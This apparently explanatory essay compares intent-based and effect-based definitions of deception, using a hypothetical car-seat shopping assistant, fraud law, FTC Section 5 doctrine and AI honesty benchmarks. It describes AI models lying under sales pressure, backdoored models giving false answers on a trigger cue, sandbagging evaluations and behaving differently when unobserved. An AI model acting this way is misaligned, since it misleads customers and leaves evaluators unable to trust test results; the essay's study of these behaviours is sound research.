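# Judging AI outputs deceptive by their effect on the listener: the consumer-law standard

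## Two ways to define deception: the speaker's mind or the listener's likely belief

Deception has two competing definitions, in everyday speech and in law. A statement is deceptive under the first if the speaker knew it was false or meant to mislead, and under the second if people who hear it are likely to end up believing something false. The two definitions often give the same result for human speakers, because people who mislead others about important matters often know they are doing it, but they match less reliably when the speaker is software.

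Suppose a retailer's website has a shopping assistant that answers customers' questions by chat. A parent asks about a child's car seat, and the assistant replies that the seat "passed every crash test". The parent buys the seat, which in fact failed a side-impact test.

The assistant runs on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text, often hundreds of billions of words, to predict how people use words (Jones and Bergen, 2024, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*). Given the text so far, the model produces a likely continuation. Developers usually train it further, rewarding some kinds of reply over others. This process doesn't guarantee that a likely continuation is true, and it could have produced the sentence about the car seat in quite different ways.

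Perhaps the retailer gave the assistant extra training and rewarded it for completed sales. The model has correct information about the failed test, and it answers questions about the seat correctly when there is nothing to sell, but it gives the false answer when a customer is about to pay. We will call this the selling assistant.

Or the training text included a manufacturer's brochure with the wrong test results, which dozens of retail sites had copied, and the model learned the error. This misinformed assistant gives the same answer to everyone, including safety inspectors and people who don't want to buy anything.

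In another case, the model has no settled information about the seat. If asked ten times in ten wordings, this guessing assistant gives several incompatible answers, all equally fluent. Text about car seats often mentions crash tests, so "passed every crash test" is a plausible way to end a sentence about one. Researchers call such an output a hallucination, meaning a fluent but false or unsupported statement that comes from the model's limits, with no sign that the model represents it as false. The term describes the guessing assistant's output exactly and the misinformed assistant's output more loosely.

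Under a speaker-centred criterion, an output is deceptive only if the speaker believed it was false, meant to mislead, or both. By this criterion, the selling assistant deceived the parent, the misinformed one made a mistake, and the guessing one is hard to classify. Under an effect standard, an output is deceptive if it is likely to give its audience a false belief, whatever the speaker believed or intended. The assistants' histories make no difference under this standard, because the parent read the same words each time, could not tell which assistant had produced them, and went home with the same seat.

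### Lies, beliefs and intentions

Most definitions of lying focus on the speaker's state of mind. Jones and Bergen quote one of the most widely accepted, from the philosopher Arnold Isenberg in 1964: a person lies by making a statement they do not believe, intending someone else to believe it. The statement need not be false. A salesman who thinks a seat failed its tests, and swears to a customer that it passed, has lied even if he misread the report and the seat did pass. Under a standard based on the effect on the listener, he would not have deceived the customer, who now believes something true.

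Deception in the ordinary sense is broader than lying in one way, because a person can deceive with a true but misleading remark, or without words. It also usually requires that someone come to hold a false belief. Most accounts of deception between people still require that the deceiver intend this.

These definitions depend on two states of mind, belief and intention. A belief represents the world as being a certain way and guides what its holder says and does in many situations. For example, a parent who believes a seat is safe will recommend it, buy it and strap a child into it. An intention is an aim that explains an act. The salesman, for instance, chose those words for the effect he expected them to have.

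Whether language models have beliefs or intentions is disputed. In Jones and Bergen's account of the debate, some philosophers hold that models have the right kind of causal and historical connection to the world to have beliefs about it or intentions towards it. Others answer that models merely learn patterns in the form of language, without enough contact with what the language is about to have either.

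Researchers can carry on without settling this if they define the words by behaviour. Saying that the shopping assistant believes something then means that the model gives that answer when someone asks it neutrally and without pressure, which is called its elicited belief. Saying that it gives a false answer intentionally means that the answer depends on the reward for sales and goes away when the developer removes that reward. Jones and Bergen list several mechanisms that could produce such behaviour. The training text may contain examples of people misleading each other, developers may have rewarded misleading replies directly, or the model may be following an instruction it has just received. A researcher who can identify the mechanism can describe the shopping assistant's behaviour without writing that it "intends" anything.

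The behavioural approach works less well for the guessing assistant. If the model's neutral answers change with the wording of the question, there is no stable elicited belief to compare with the reply, so a rule that relies on that comparison gives no result or an arbitrary one.

An effect standard needs none of this, which is much of why it appeals to people who distrust talk of machine minds. But Jones and Bergen warn that a definition broad enough to cover every false or misleading output risks giving up the tools for distinguishing random errors from falsehoods that respond to rewards or instructions. They think systems that produce the second kind of falsehood certainly pose different dangers, and may be more dangerous in malicious hands.

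### Fraud and consumer protection

Judges faced this choice long before computers. Under the common law, the body of rules that English and later American courts built up case by case, fraud depends on the speaker's state of mind. Lawyers call the guilty state of mind scienter, which means knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is. The leading English authority is the House of Lords' *Derry v Peek* (1889), whose facts show that a statement can be quite misleading without being fraudulent.

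In February 1883 the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth issued a prospectus inviting the public to buy shares. In it they stated that the company's special Act of Parliament gave it the right to use steam power instead of horses, but the Act allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek said he relied on this statement when he bought shares. The Board then consented to steam only on certain stretches of track, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit. He lost at trial, won in the Court of Appeal and lost again in the House of Lords, then the highest court in the country.

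Lord Halsbury, one of the five judges, thought the statement in the prospectus was untrue and had no doubt that it was "well calculated to mislead" the people likely to take shares, who would know nothing of the technical rules on tramways. He still agreed to clear the directors, because the evidence was consistent with their not having meant to deceive anyone. One director, a barrister named Wilde, had known that the Board's consent was necessary but took it as practically given, since the Board had seen the plans and raised no objection. Another had understood from the company's solicitors that everything was in order for using steam power.

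Under Lord Herschell's test, a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, careless whether it is true or false. A speaker who honestly believes the statement does not commit fraud, even if he formed the belief carelessly and on poor grounds. Poor grounds matter only as evidence, because a court may conclude from them that he did not really hold the belief. A speaker who deliberately ignores the facts is as guilty as one who knew them. Motive is irrelevant, so a director who knowingly misstates the company's rights commits fraud even if he wishes the investor well.

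If we assume for the sake of argument that a model can have a state of mind, and judge the shopping assistants as the directors were judged, the selling assistant commits fraud and the misinformed one does not. For the guessing assistant, the closest passage is Lord Herschell's discussion of people who assert things without knowing whether they are true. He would hold them liable only if they were conscious of their ignorance, because anyone who makes an innocent mistake is ignorant without knowing it. The verdict would therefore depend on whether the model registers its own uncertainty when it makes a flat claim, which is probably harder to find out than what it believes about the seat.

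Lord Herschell reached his conclusion "with some reluctance". He saw a good case for making carelessness in a prospectus a legal wrong, but thought that the legislature would have to do it and that judges should not stretch the word "fraud" to cover it. English courts have since allowed claims for careless misstatement on other legal grounds, but his test for deceit still stands.

In American consumer law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, without requiring proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or intended to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), which enforces the section, asks whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably about something that matters to the consumer's choice. An unqualified assurance about the safety of a child's car seat clearly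 matters to that choice.

Section 5 does not require intent to deceive because it exists mainly to protect the public, not to punish wrongdoers, as the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *FTC v. Freecom* (2005). The "cardinal factor" is the likely effect on the mind of the ordinary consumer. The companies in that case had told customers to expect about $80 a month from one small vending machine. An independent operator testified that his machines averaged $18, and a market surveyor who worked for the companies put the average in the low thirties. The trial judge had called the FTC's case groundless, partly because the companies' owner had never made the claims himself and the agency had not presented a long series of injured customers. The Tenth Circuit rejected both reasons. The FTC did not have to prove that any consumer had relied on the figure or lost money by it to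 establish a violation.

State of mind matters later, when the FTC seeks to make an individual personally repay consumers. It must then show that he knew or should have known of the misrepresentations. Section 5 therefore separates the question of whether a statement was deceptive from the question of whether a particular person is to blame for it. The law of fraud decides the two together. In *Derry v Peek*, a finding of fraud would have settled both, and Lord Bramwell was openly glad to exonerate "five men of good character and conduct". Calling a statement deceptive under Section 5 is a much milder accusation, or none at all.

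### Who applies the label, and for what

For a regulator, the label "deceptive" is a ground for acting against a company, never against the model. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 25 September 2026 that he would resist "this anthropomorphising of these tools", and suggested that the developers who instruct them would be liable for harm, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct*. He was talking about AI agents that had got into other organisations' data, but the same approach easily applies to chatbots that mislead shoppers. The car-seat reply reached the parent as the retailer's claim. Even in a fraud suit, a court would examine the state of mind of the retailer's staff.

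In practice, the FTC might still treat the same sentence differently depending on how the assistant came to produce it. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) invited comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. According to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), a legal commentary, errors that stem from technological limits, such as hallucinations, do not by themselves raise Section 5 concerns under the draft. That exception looks odd if only the effect on the listener counts, since the guessing assistant misleads the parent as much as the selling one does. It makes more sense if the FTC is judging the company's general promise to aim for accurate answers within the limits of the technology, because a hallucination is compatible with that promise, while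 secretly training the assistant to push sales would break it.

Developers apply the label to their own products in the safety reports they often publish with new models. A finding of deception there bears on whether to release the model and what to repair first. The choice of repair depends heavily on how the model came to produce the sentence. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, argue that hallucination calls for better training data and model design, while deception calls for adversarial testing, causal tests and governance measures. Accurate crash-test records would correct the misinformed assistant and probably help the guessing one, but they would not help with the selling assistant, which already has the right information.

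Benchmark designers have to be the most explicit about how they define deception, because they must write a scoring rule before testing any model. Under a speaker-centred criterion, they need each model's reply to the customer and its elicited belief, and they count a case as deceptive only where the two conflict. Under an effect standard, they need the reply, the crash-test record and some evidence of what parents would take the reply to mean. The choice can reverse a ranking. A model that hallucinates constantly but never contradicts its own elicited beliefs would get a perfect honesty score under the speaker-centred criterion. The effect standard might rank it last, behind a model that knowingly misstates a test result once in a thousand conversations and is otherwise accurate.

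## How research on language models defines deception

To count deceptive outputs, researchers have to decide what a speaker must believe and intend for an output to qualify. Their definitions range from strict to fairly loose. The strictest come from philosophy, where writers have tested each condition against difficult cases.

### Lying and deceiving in philosophy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying. The speaker must make a statement (so silence can't be a lie), address it to another person, believe it is false, and intend someone to believe it. The last two conditions come close to Isenberg's version. A statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it.

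Suppose the car seat did well in a frontal crash test but failed the side-impact test. A parent asks whether it is safe, and a salesman who knows both results answers, "It did very well in the frontal test." He has not lied, because he believes what he says. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement meant to mislead.

On the traditional definition, deceiving means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A palter can count, but deception, unlike lying, requires success. If the parent looks up the side-impact result and isn't taken in, the salesman has only tried to deceive. Section 5 is easier to satisfy in this respect, since the FTC needs to show only that consumers are likely to be misled.

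The dictionary defines deceiving more simply, as causing someone to believe what is false. The encyclopedia's objection is that people can do this by accident. For example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him. Others accept that deception can be unintentional. Chisholm and Feehan, writing in 1977, counted as a deceiver anyone who causes another person to acquire or keep a false belief, or who merely allows it to happen. Their definition is the closest in philosophy to an effect standard.

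If we use the behavioural senses of "belief" and "intention", the selling assistant both lies to the parent and deceives them. The misinformed assistant does neither under the traditional definitions, though it deceives under Chisholm and Feehan's. The encyclopedia describes a case similar to the guessing assistant's. Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. The traditional definition doesn't count this as deception because Michael didn't believe the bridge was unsafe. The philosopher Thomas Carson discusses an amended version that does count it, under which it is enough that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true. The guessing assistant meets that condition, but Michael also intended to convince Gertrude, and nothing in the guessing assistant's history corresponds to that intention.

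### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turns the philosophical definition of lying into a test. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that a receiver believe it. Each of the roughly 1,500 examples concerns a fact on record, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A human-written "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful. The researchers also ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is a simple yes or no. Another language model then identifies the answer each reply gives, and a program compares these answers.

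If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and do not count a lie. They also don't count evasive replies as lies, and they leave out omissions. They build intent into the prompts rather than check for it, choosing situations in which a false reply could plausibly mislead someone. The score therefore measures whether a model contradicts its neutral answers under pressure.

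The person misled may not be the user. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six types of pressure prompt in the MASK benchmark, including requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods and requests to write disinformation. A user who orders disinformation knows it is false, so anyone misled would be a later reader. Judged by its effect on the listener, this differs from a chatbot misleading its own customer, but both cases add to the same MASK score.

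Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list lie rates for ten of them in the main text. These ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the comparison of honesty with accuracy is probably the more lasting result. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to lie more (rank correlation −0.60 between computing power and honesty).

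The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic verdicts agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. As a further check, they took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. This agreement is decent, but about one label in seven is open to dispute, so the one-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 Preview means very little.

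MASK would classify the selling assistant as a liar if one of the pressure prompts resembled a sale. It would rate the misinformed assistant as honest but inaccurate. The guessing assistant would have "no belief" about the seat, so its false assurance would not lower its honesty score.

### Separate scores for intention and behaviour

MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral prompt as its honest one. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, argue that researchers cannot assume this, because a model might also answer falsely when the prompt is harmless. They define deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false, and they measure it with logic puzzles whose answers are certain.

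In each puzzle, the model reads a shuffled list of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres". Contact passes along a chain of people in one direction only, and exists only where the listed facts establish it. The model must say whether the first person in the chain can reach the last. The answer is yes unless one link is missing, in which case the researchers then ask a shorter question about people on either side of the gap.

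Their deceptive intention score measures whether a model's errors lean one way:

$$\rho = \log \sqrt{\frac{\Pr(\text{Yes} \mid L)}{\Pr(\text{No} \mid B)} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{No} \mid L')}{\Pr(\text{Yes} \mid B')}}$$

Here $L$ is a complete chain and $B$ a broken one. $L'$ and $B'$ are versions with the question reversed ("cannot contact"), which cancels out any general preference for the word "yes". The score is zero if the model is equally reliable on both kinds of chain. If it answers correctly for 90% of complete chains and 45% of broken ones in both wordings, $\rho$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Wu and colleagues call a positive score fabrication, since the model fills in missing links, and a negative score concealment, since it overlooks links that are there.

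The deceptive behaviour score measures how often a model contradicts itself about the missing link:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\delta_{+}\,\delta_{-}}, \qquad \delta_{+} = \Pr(\text{wrong on the long question and right on the short one})$$

$\delta_{-}$ is the same probability for the reversed questions. Wu and colleagues treat the short answer as the model's belief and the long answer as what it chose to express, because psychologists have found that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to reveal what a person really believes.

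The researchers acknowledge that neither score alone is enough to show deception. Errors that lean one way could come from a settled false belief, and contradictions could come from guessing at hard questions. They treat high scores on both measures together as strong evidence of deception.

They tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 questions of each type at each length. Both scores generally rose as the chains grew. Stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini began to show deceptive behaviour at 20 people, while the smaller phi-4 did so at five. Across the models, the two scores had a rank correlation above 0.69. Newer models did not always do better. For example, the intention score rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

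Wu and colleagues read the correlation as a sign that the models are deceiving and not just failing. But nobody gains from a false answer about whether Lucy Young can reach a stranger, and an ordinary reasoning failure could produce the same pattern. A model might lose track of a long chain, assume that it connects, and then notice the gap when the question is short. Even lopsided guessing can raise both scores. A model that ignored the facts and asserted contact four times in five would have an intention score of $\log 4$, about 1.39, and a behaviour score of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, although it has no belief for its answers to contradict.

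The method separates the three shopping assistants better than MASK does if we adapt it to compare answers at the checkout with answers to a simple neutral question. The selling assistant errs in the seat's favour and contradicts itself. The misinformed one errs in the same direction but is consistent, which Wu and colleagues call hallucination. They call the guessing assistant's behaviour guessing, so their use of "hallucination" is nearly the reverse of ours. The guessing assistant contradicts itself but errs in no particular direction, so it should not score as deceptive. But if most writing about car seats praises them, its guesses will lean towards "passed", and it could score as deceptive on both measures for the same reason as the lopsided guesser.

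### Excluding ordinary error

A third group of researchers has a judge look for signs of an attempt to mislead. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, call a response deceptive if it systematically misleads in service of some objective other than giving the user truthful information. They give a monitoring model the question, the correct answer, and the tested model's written reasoning and final reply. The monitor flags a response only if the response makes or materially helps an attempt to mislead someone. It does not flag ordinary errors, openly harmful behaviour without deception, or deceptive plans that the model considered and rejected. If the evidence is insufficient, the monitor classifies the response as not deceptive.

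Under this rubric, the misinformed and guessing assistants are not deceptive. The selling assistant counts as deceptive only if something reveals the attempt to deceive, such as a line in its reasoning about closing the sale. If its reasoning never mentions the sale, the same false reply looks like a mistake. Audits that score misleading outputs from transcripts alone avoid this problem because they don't require evidence of a motive.

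The researchers ran three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on existing benchmarks. Under neutral instructions that did not ask for falsehoods, the monitor flagged 11% to 57% of responses on DeceptionBench, whose scenarios involve conflicting motives and outside pressure, and 8% to 27% on items from MASK. On ThoughtCrime, a set of ethically charged choices, it flagged almost nothing until the researchers asked for false answers. The monitor's labels closely matched those of human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.916 for deceptive responses (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms).

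Asad and colleagues then asked the models how likely each answer was to be true (reported belief) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (reported commitment). For Qwen and GLM under neutral instructions, reported belief was 0.22 to 0.49 lower on flagged answers than on unflagged ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, while reported commitment was only 0.02 to 0.18 lower. When annotators compared pairs of deceptive answers, they said in 78% of comparisons that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher reported commitment. A reader may well find an answer convincing, then, even when the model rates it as unlikely to be true.

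Low reported belief also helped identify flagged answers. For Qwen, a randomly chosen flagged answer on DeceptionBench had lower reported belief than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 88% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure for GLM was 72%.

The method failed on some models trained to have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular cue triggers. These models answered factual questions correctly until an irrelevant cue appeared, such as a female name in the user's message, and then gave false answers. Two of them, built on Gemma and Qwen, rated their own false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be true on average. Asad and colleagues conclude that these models behave as though they believe the falsehoods.

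A retailer could therefore train an assistant to misstate crash-test results to certain customers, and the assistant might report that it believed what it said. A test based on the assistant's beliefs would not classify its statements as deceptive, since only the retailer would have intended to deceive.

### Definitions that drop mental states

Other researchers try to define deception by what a system does, without reference to what it believes. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, describe their definition as "agnostic to assumed beliefs". It refers to misrepresenting reality, apparently strategic misleading and a lack of transparency. But its examples of misrepresentation include "knowingly false information", which depends on what the system believes. Its transparency element covers a failure to acknowledge uncertainty, which fits the guessing assistant's flat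 assurance fairly well.

Their experiment doesn't test these boundaries. They put each of 38 models in a party game as the secret leader of one team, at the moment when other players demanded to know which team it was on. Every model lied at least once. They ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, too few to compare lie rates.

The best-known functional definition comes from the 2024 survey *AI Deception* by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, which shares its title with a later survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues. Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. They look for a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs, rather than for wants and beliefs in the system, and ask whether the pattern arises because the system is optimising for something other than truth.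 The definition excludes accidental falsehoods.

The selling assistant easily fits this definition, since it regularly gives a false answer in pursuit of sales. The misinformed assistant is harder to classify. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists imitating misinformation among the behaviours that Park and colleagues discuss as possible deception, along with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bluffing and cheating on evaluations. The misinformed assistant imitates the manufacturer's brochure because developers trained it to predict text, which is a different objective from telling the truth. If predicting text counts as "some outcome other than" truth, nearly every repeated error of a language model is deceptive. Otherwise, the definition needs a way to tell which objectives count, and intent is the obvious candidate. The guessing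 assistant probably falls outside the definition, because its answers follow no regular pattern.

Chen and colleagues offer a more formal account, adapted from biologists' work on animal signals. A signaller sends a signal, a receiver forms a belief and acts on it, and the signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
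3. The receiver's belief is out of line with the signaller's belief.

The third condition depends on what the signaller believes, which is odd in a definition that is meant to avoid mental states. Chen and colleagues add that the receiver's belief need not be false. A salesman who wrongly thinks a sound seat failed its tests, and sells it by claiming that it passed, would therefore satisfy all three conditions. An effect standard would find no deception, because the customer ends up with a true belief.

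Chen and colleagues also propose three signs that a false output is part of a strategy: the output becomes more likely as the gain from it increases, it recurs reliably in similar situations, and it measurably changes what receivers believe and do. Without these signs, an error may help the signaller by luck, as when a fabricated reference looks insightful and earns good feedback from a user. They similarly treat any gains from what some philosophers call bullshit, meaning indifference to whether one's words are true, as by-products until a reliable pattern develops.

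Under these tests, the selling assistant is deceptive because it gives its false answer when a purchase is near and so sells more seats. The misinformed assistant may sell just as many, but a sale doesn't make it more likely to give its answer, and it shares the parent's false belief. The guessing assistant doesn't reliably repeat its answer and has no stable belief, which the third condition requires. But if the retailer kept training it on completed sales, "passed every crash test" would earn more reward than the alternatives, and the guess could become a strategy without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

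Even these looser definitions differ from consumer law, because they depend on what the false belief does for the speaker. Park and colleagues require it to be a means to some outcome other than truth, and Chen and colleagues require a gain. Section 5 is instead about the effect on the consumer. Suppose the misinformed assistant wrongly told a parent that a safe seat had failed its test, and the parent bought a seat elsewhere. The retailer would lose a sale, so Chen and colleagues' first condition would not be met, but the parent would still have made a choice based on a false claim about safety.

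Jones and Bergen adopt a broad definition of deception that is probably the closest in the research to consumer law. They use "deception" for influencing people by inducing false beliefs in them, whether or not the system does so strategically, and reserve "strategic deception" for systems that can give true answers but selectively give false ones when rewards or instructions favour it. They admit that the broad sense departs from ordinary usage, and that "misleading output" might be a better name for the non-strategic kind. They keep the broad sense partly because experiments often can't distinguish the two kinds, and partly because plain hallucinations also make people's sources of information less reliable.

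### What intent is supposed to predict

Researchers want the definition to include intent, or a substitute for it, because mistakes and strategies should behave differently outside the test. A safety inspector has a good chance of finding the misinformed assistant's error and estimating how often it occurs. An inspector who tests the selling assistant but never reaches the checkout would record an error rate of zero, and the retailer would deploy the assistant based on that result.

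The worry is more serious when evaluators are testing for something worse than false claims about car seats. Chen and colleagues describe "sandbagging", in which a system deliberately underperforms in an evaluation, hiding abilities that appear later. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* treats the deception of evaluators as a danger in its own right, and one that could make many other serious risks worse. If a model changes its answers when it is being tested, developers can't rely on its test results to judge anything else it might do.

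Some evidence suggests that dishonest tendencies carry over from one setting to another. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning an overpayment and hiding a product defect, and found that models that assigned higher value to the honest outcomes lied less on MASK. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 unethical answers to moral dilemmas, without telling it to deceive. They then showed it pairs of its own responses and asked which it would be more likely to give. On DeceptionBench, which was not part of the training, it chose the deceptive response 73.5% of the time, up from 31% before training. It could still identify deceptive responses when asked.

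This is suggestive, but a model's prediction about itself is weaker evidence than its behaviour, and neither experiment compared how models behave with and without someone checking. The prediction that matters most to researchers is therefore still inferred from how incentives work. Whether it justifies keeping intent in the label is a separate question. An evaluator can test the shopping assistant by asking about the same seat with and without a sale at stake, then repeating both versions with and without signs that an inspector is present. If the false answer appears only when a sale is at stake and nobody seems to be watching, ordinary test results will understate how often parents hear it.

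## The FTC's deception test, element by element

The FTC can decide whether the car-seat reply was deceptive without any such experiment, because its test concerns the reply and the people who read it. The current test comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter the agency sent in October 1983 to John Dingell, chair of the congressional committee that had asked about its policy. Congress had never defined "deceptive", so the FTC used the letter to set out the principles that decided cases had in common.

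The statement breaks the test into three elements: a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead the consumer, the consumer must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning important to the consumer's choice. The statement is not a statute, but courts apply its test, and the FTC (2016) restated it almost unchanged in a policy on advertisements that look like news or other content.

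### Claims that are likely to mislead

A representation is any claim that words, pictures or conduct convey to consumers. "Passed every crash test" is an express claim, because its meaning is clear from the words alone. Identifying an implied claim requires more interpretation. In 1975 the FTC ruled against Warner-Lambert, the maker of Listerine mouthwash, over a label that had "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a recommendation for "Colds and Resultant Sore Throats". Neither phrase states that killing germs will stop a cold, but the FTC found that buyers would infer this false claim from the two together.

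The FTC judges what a whole message conveys, which lawyers call its net impression, and not only the truth of each sentence. Otherwise, an advertiser could mislead people with a picture or with the arrangement of true sentences. If the commissioners can't tell from the advertisement itself what it implies, they turn to surveys, expert opinion or consumers' testimony.

An objective claim usually also implies that the seller has grounds for it, so the FTC treats such a claim as deceptive if the seller lacks a reasonable basis for it. Suppose the retailer has no crash-test records for the seat, and its assistant guesses and tells the parent that the seat passed. On this reasoning, the reply misleads the parent about the evidence even if the seat would have passed.

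As in *Freecom*, the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived. If it had to wait for victims, it would usually act too late. It would also miss many of them, since people who are still deceived don't know they have anything to complain about.

Corpay, which sold fuel cards to businesses and was called FleetCor until 2024, tried to defend its advertised discounts by disputing that customers had complained about them. In *Federal Trade Commission versus Corpay, Inc* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, Judge Rosenbaum answered that a false advertisement can be likely to deceive even if nobody complains.

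### Half-truths and silence

Here, an omission means leaving out a fact whose absence makes what was conveyed misleading. The salesman's true but misleading statement about the frontal crash test is a clear example.

The circumstances of a sale can imply a claim. In *Peacock Buick* (1975), the FTC considered a dealer who sold nearly new used cars at close to list price without revealing how previous owners had used them. Some buyers would assume from the price that nobody had used the car in a way that seriously reduced its value. The dealer had to correct that assumption, even though he had never stated it. Similarly, anyone who offers a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose.

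The FTC treats pure silence differently, accepting that leaving out a useful fact isn't always deceptive. In a 1976 case, its lawyers accused a seller of letting tourists believe that unmarked crafts on sale in Alaska were made by Alaska Natives. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because the lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed this.

The commissioners gave a fuller reason in *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel when a driver loosened the fuel cap. Consumers may hold so many mistaken ideas about a product that no seller could correct them all. The commissioners held that the company's failure to warn farmers properly was unfair but not deceptive. Under the separate test for unfairness, the other half of Section 5, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits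 do not outweigh.

Whether an omission counts as a half-truth or as silence depends on what the customer has asked and what the seller has already conveyed. A shopping assistant that answers a question about delivery times without mentioning the car seat's side-impact test has said nothing about safety. But the retailer still implies that the seat is fit to carry a child by offering it for sale.

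### A consumer acting reasonably

Under the second element, sellers aren't liable for every possible misreading. The FTC's standard illustration comes from *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963), a case about a swimming aid advertised as "invisible". The commissioners observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry is made in Denmark, but that this doesn't make it deceptive to sell Danish pastry baked in America. They also didn't think swimmers would expect the device to be literally invisible.

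If reasonable consumers take an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if it is the less common reading. A footnote in the 1983 statement reads, "A material practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive." The FTC set no percentage there, but a court had suggested in an earlier case about Firestone tyres that 10% or 15% of buyers would be enough.

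If a seller aims a message at a particular group, such as children, doctors or terminally ill people, the FTC also asks how a reasonable member of that group would take it. It recognises that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. Its complaint in *Travel King* (1975) concerned seriously ill people who were sold trips abroad for an "operation" that did not exist. The FTC would judge a prescription drug advertisement addressed to doctors by what doctors know.

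Puffery, or exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, is not deceptive under this element because it is unlikely to give reasonable people a false belief. "The best car seat in the world" would probably qualify. But sellers can't turn a factual claim into puffery by making it extravagant. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take the phrase literally. The FTC agreed that "miracle" has looser uses, but found that here it would lead people to believe the company's other claims about how well the antenna worked.

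The FTC generally doesn't challenge an opinion if consumers understand whose it is and how far to rely on it. It can act if the speaker doesn't honestly hold the opinion or misstates the basis for it, or if listeners reasonably take it as a statement of fact. It generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact because people tend to rely on it as one.

### Why small print often fails

Since the net impression decides the case, a seller can't escape liability just by including the truth somewhere. In one advertisement, for example, Corpay promised savings of 5¢ a gallon and named six fuel brands, including Chevron and Texaco, whose stations accepted the card. Tiny print at the bottom excluded fuel bought at those six brands and limited the rebate to 2,000 gallons a quarter. The FTC's data analyst calculated that customers with one of the cards advertised at 5¢ saved an average of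 0.1¢ a gallon.

Corpay argued that an asterisk led readers to the conditions. Judge Rosenbaum rejected this for two reasons. First, the print was too small to suggest that customers had read it, and Corpay had made larger versions so that its own employees could read it. Second, a customer who did read it would have found vague terms that contradicted the main text. She quoted another appeals court's rule that a disclaimer helps only if it is prominent and clear enough "to change the apparent meaning of the claims" and leave an accurate impression.

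A true footnote may not correct a misleading headline, because a consumer may glance at the headline and never read the text below it. But in *D.L. Blair* (1973), where a headline about a contest may have been misleading, nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it. The FTC has also accepted small print for details of limited importance.

If a salesman gets into someone's home by misrepresenting the purpose of his visit, the company may have broken the law even if he explains everything before the customer signs. Nor does an accurate label excuse a misleading advertisement. A money-back guarantee doesn't excuse one either, because customers still lose time and money returning the product.

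By the same reasoning, a notice under the chat window that "answers may contain errors" would protect the retailer only if it changed what parents take "passed every crash test" to mean. A general warning is much less likely to do that than a correction of the particular claim.

### Materiality

The third element, materiality, requires the claim to be likely to affect what consumers buy or do, because a false belief that changes nobody's choices does no harm that concerns the FTC. The FTC calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept", since a consumer who would have chosen differently without the claim has already been injured.

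In *J.B. Williams* (1965), the maker of Geritol advertised the tonic for tiredness, but it helped only the small minority of tired people who lacked iron. The FTC found this information material because it concerned whether the tonic would work for the buyer.

Usually the FTC doesn't need separate evidence, because it presumes that certain claims matter:

- express claims
- implied claims that the seller intended to make
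- claims that significantly involve health or safety, and often those about a product's central features, such as its cost or what it does

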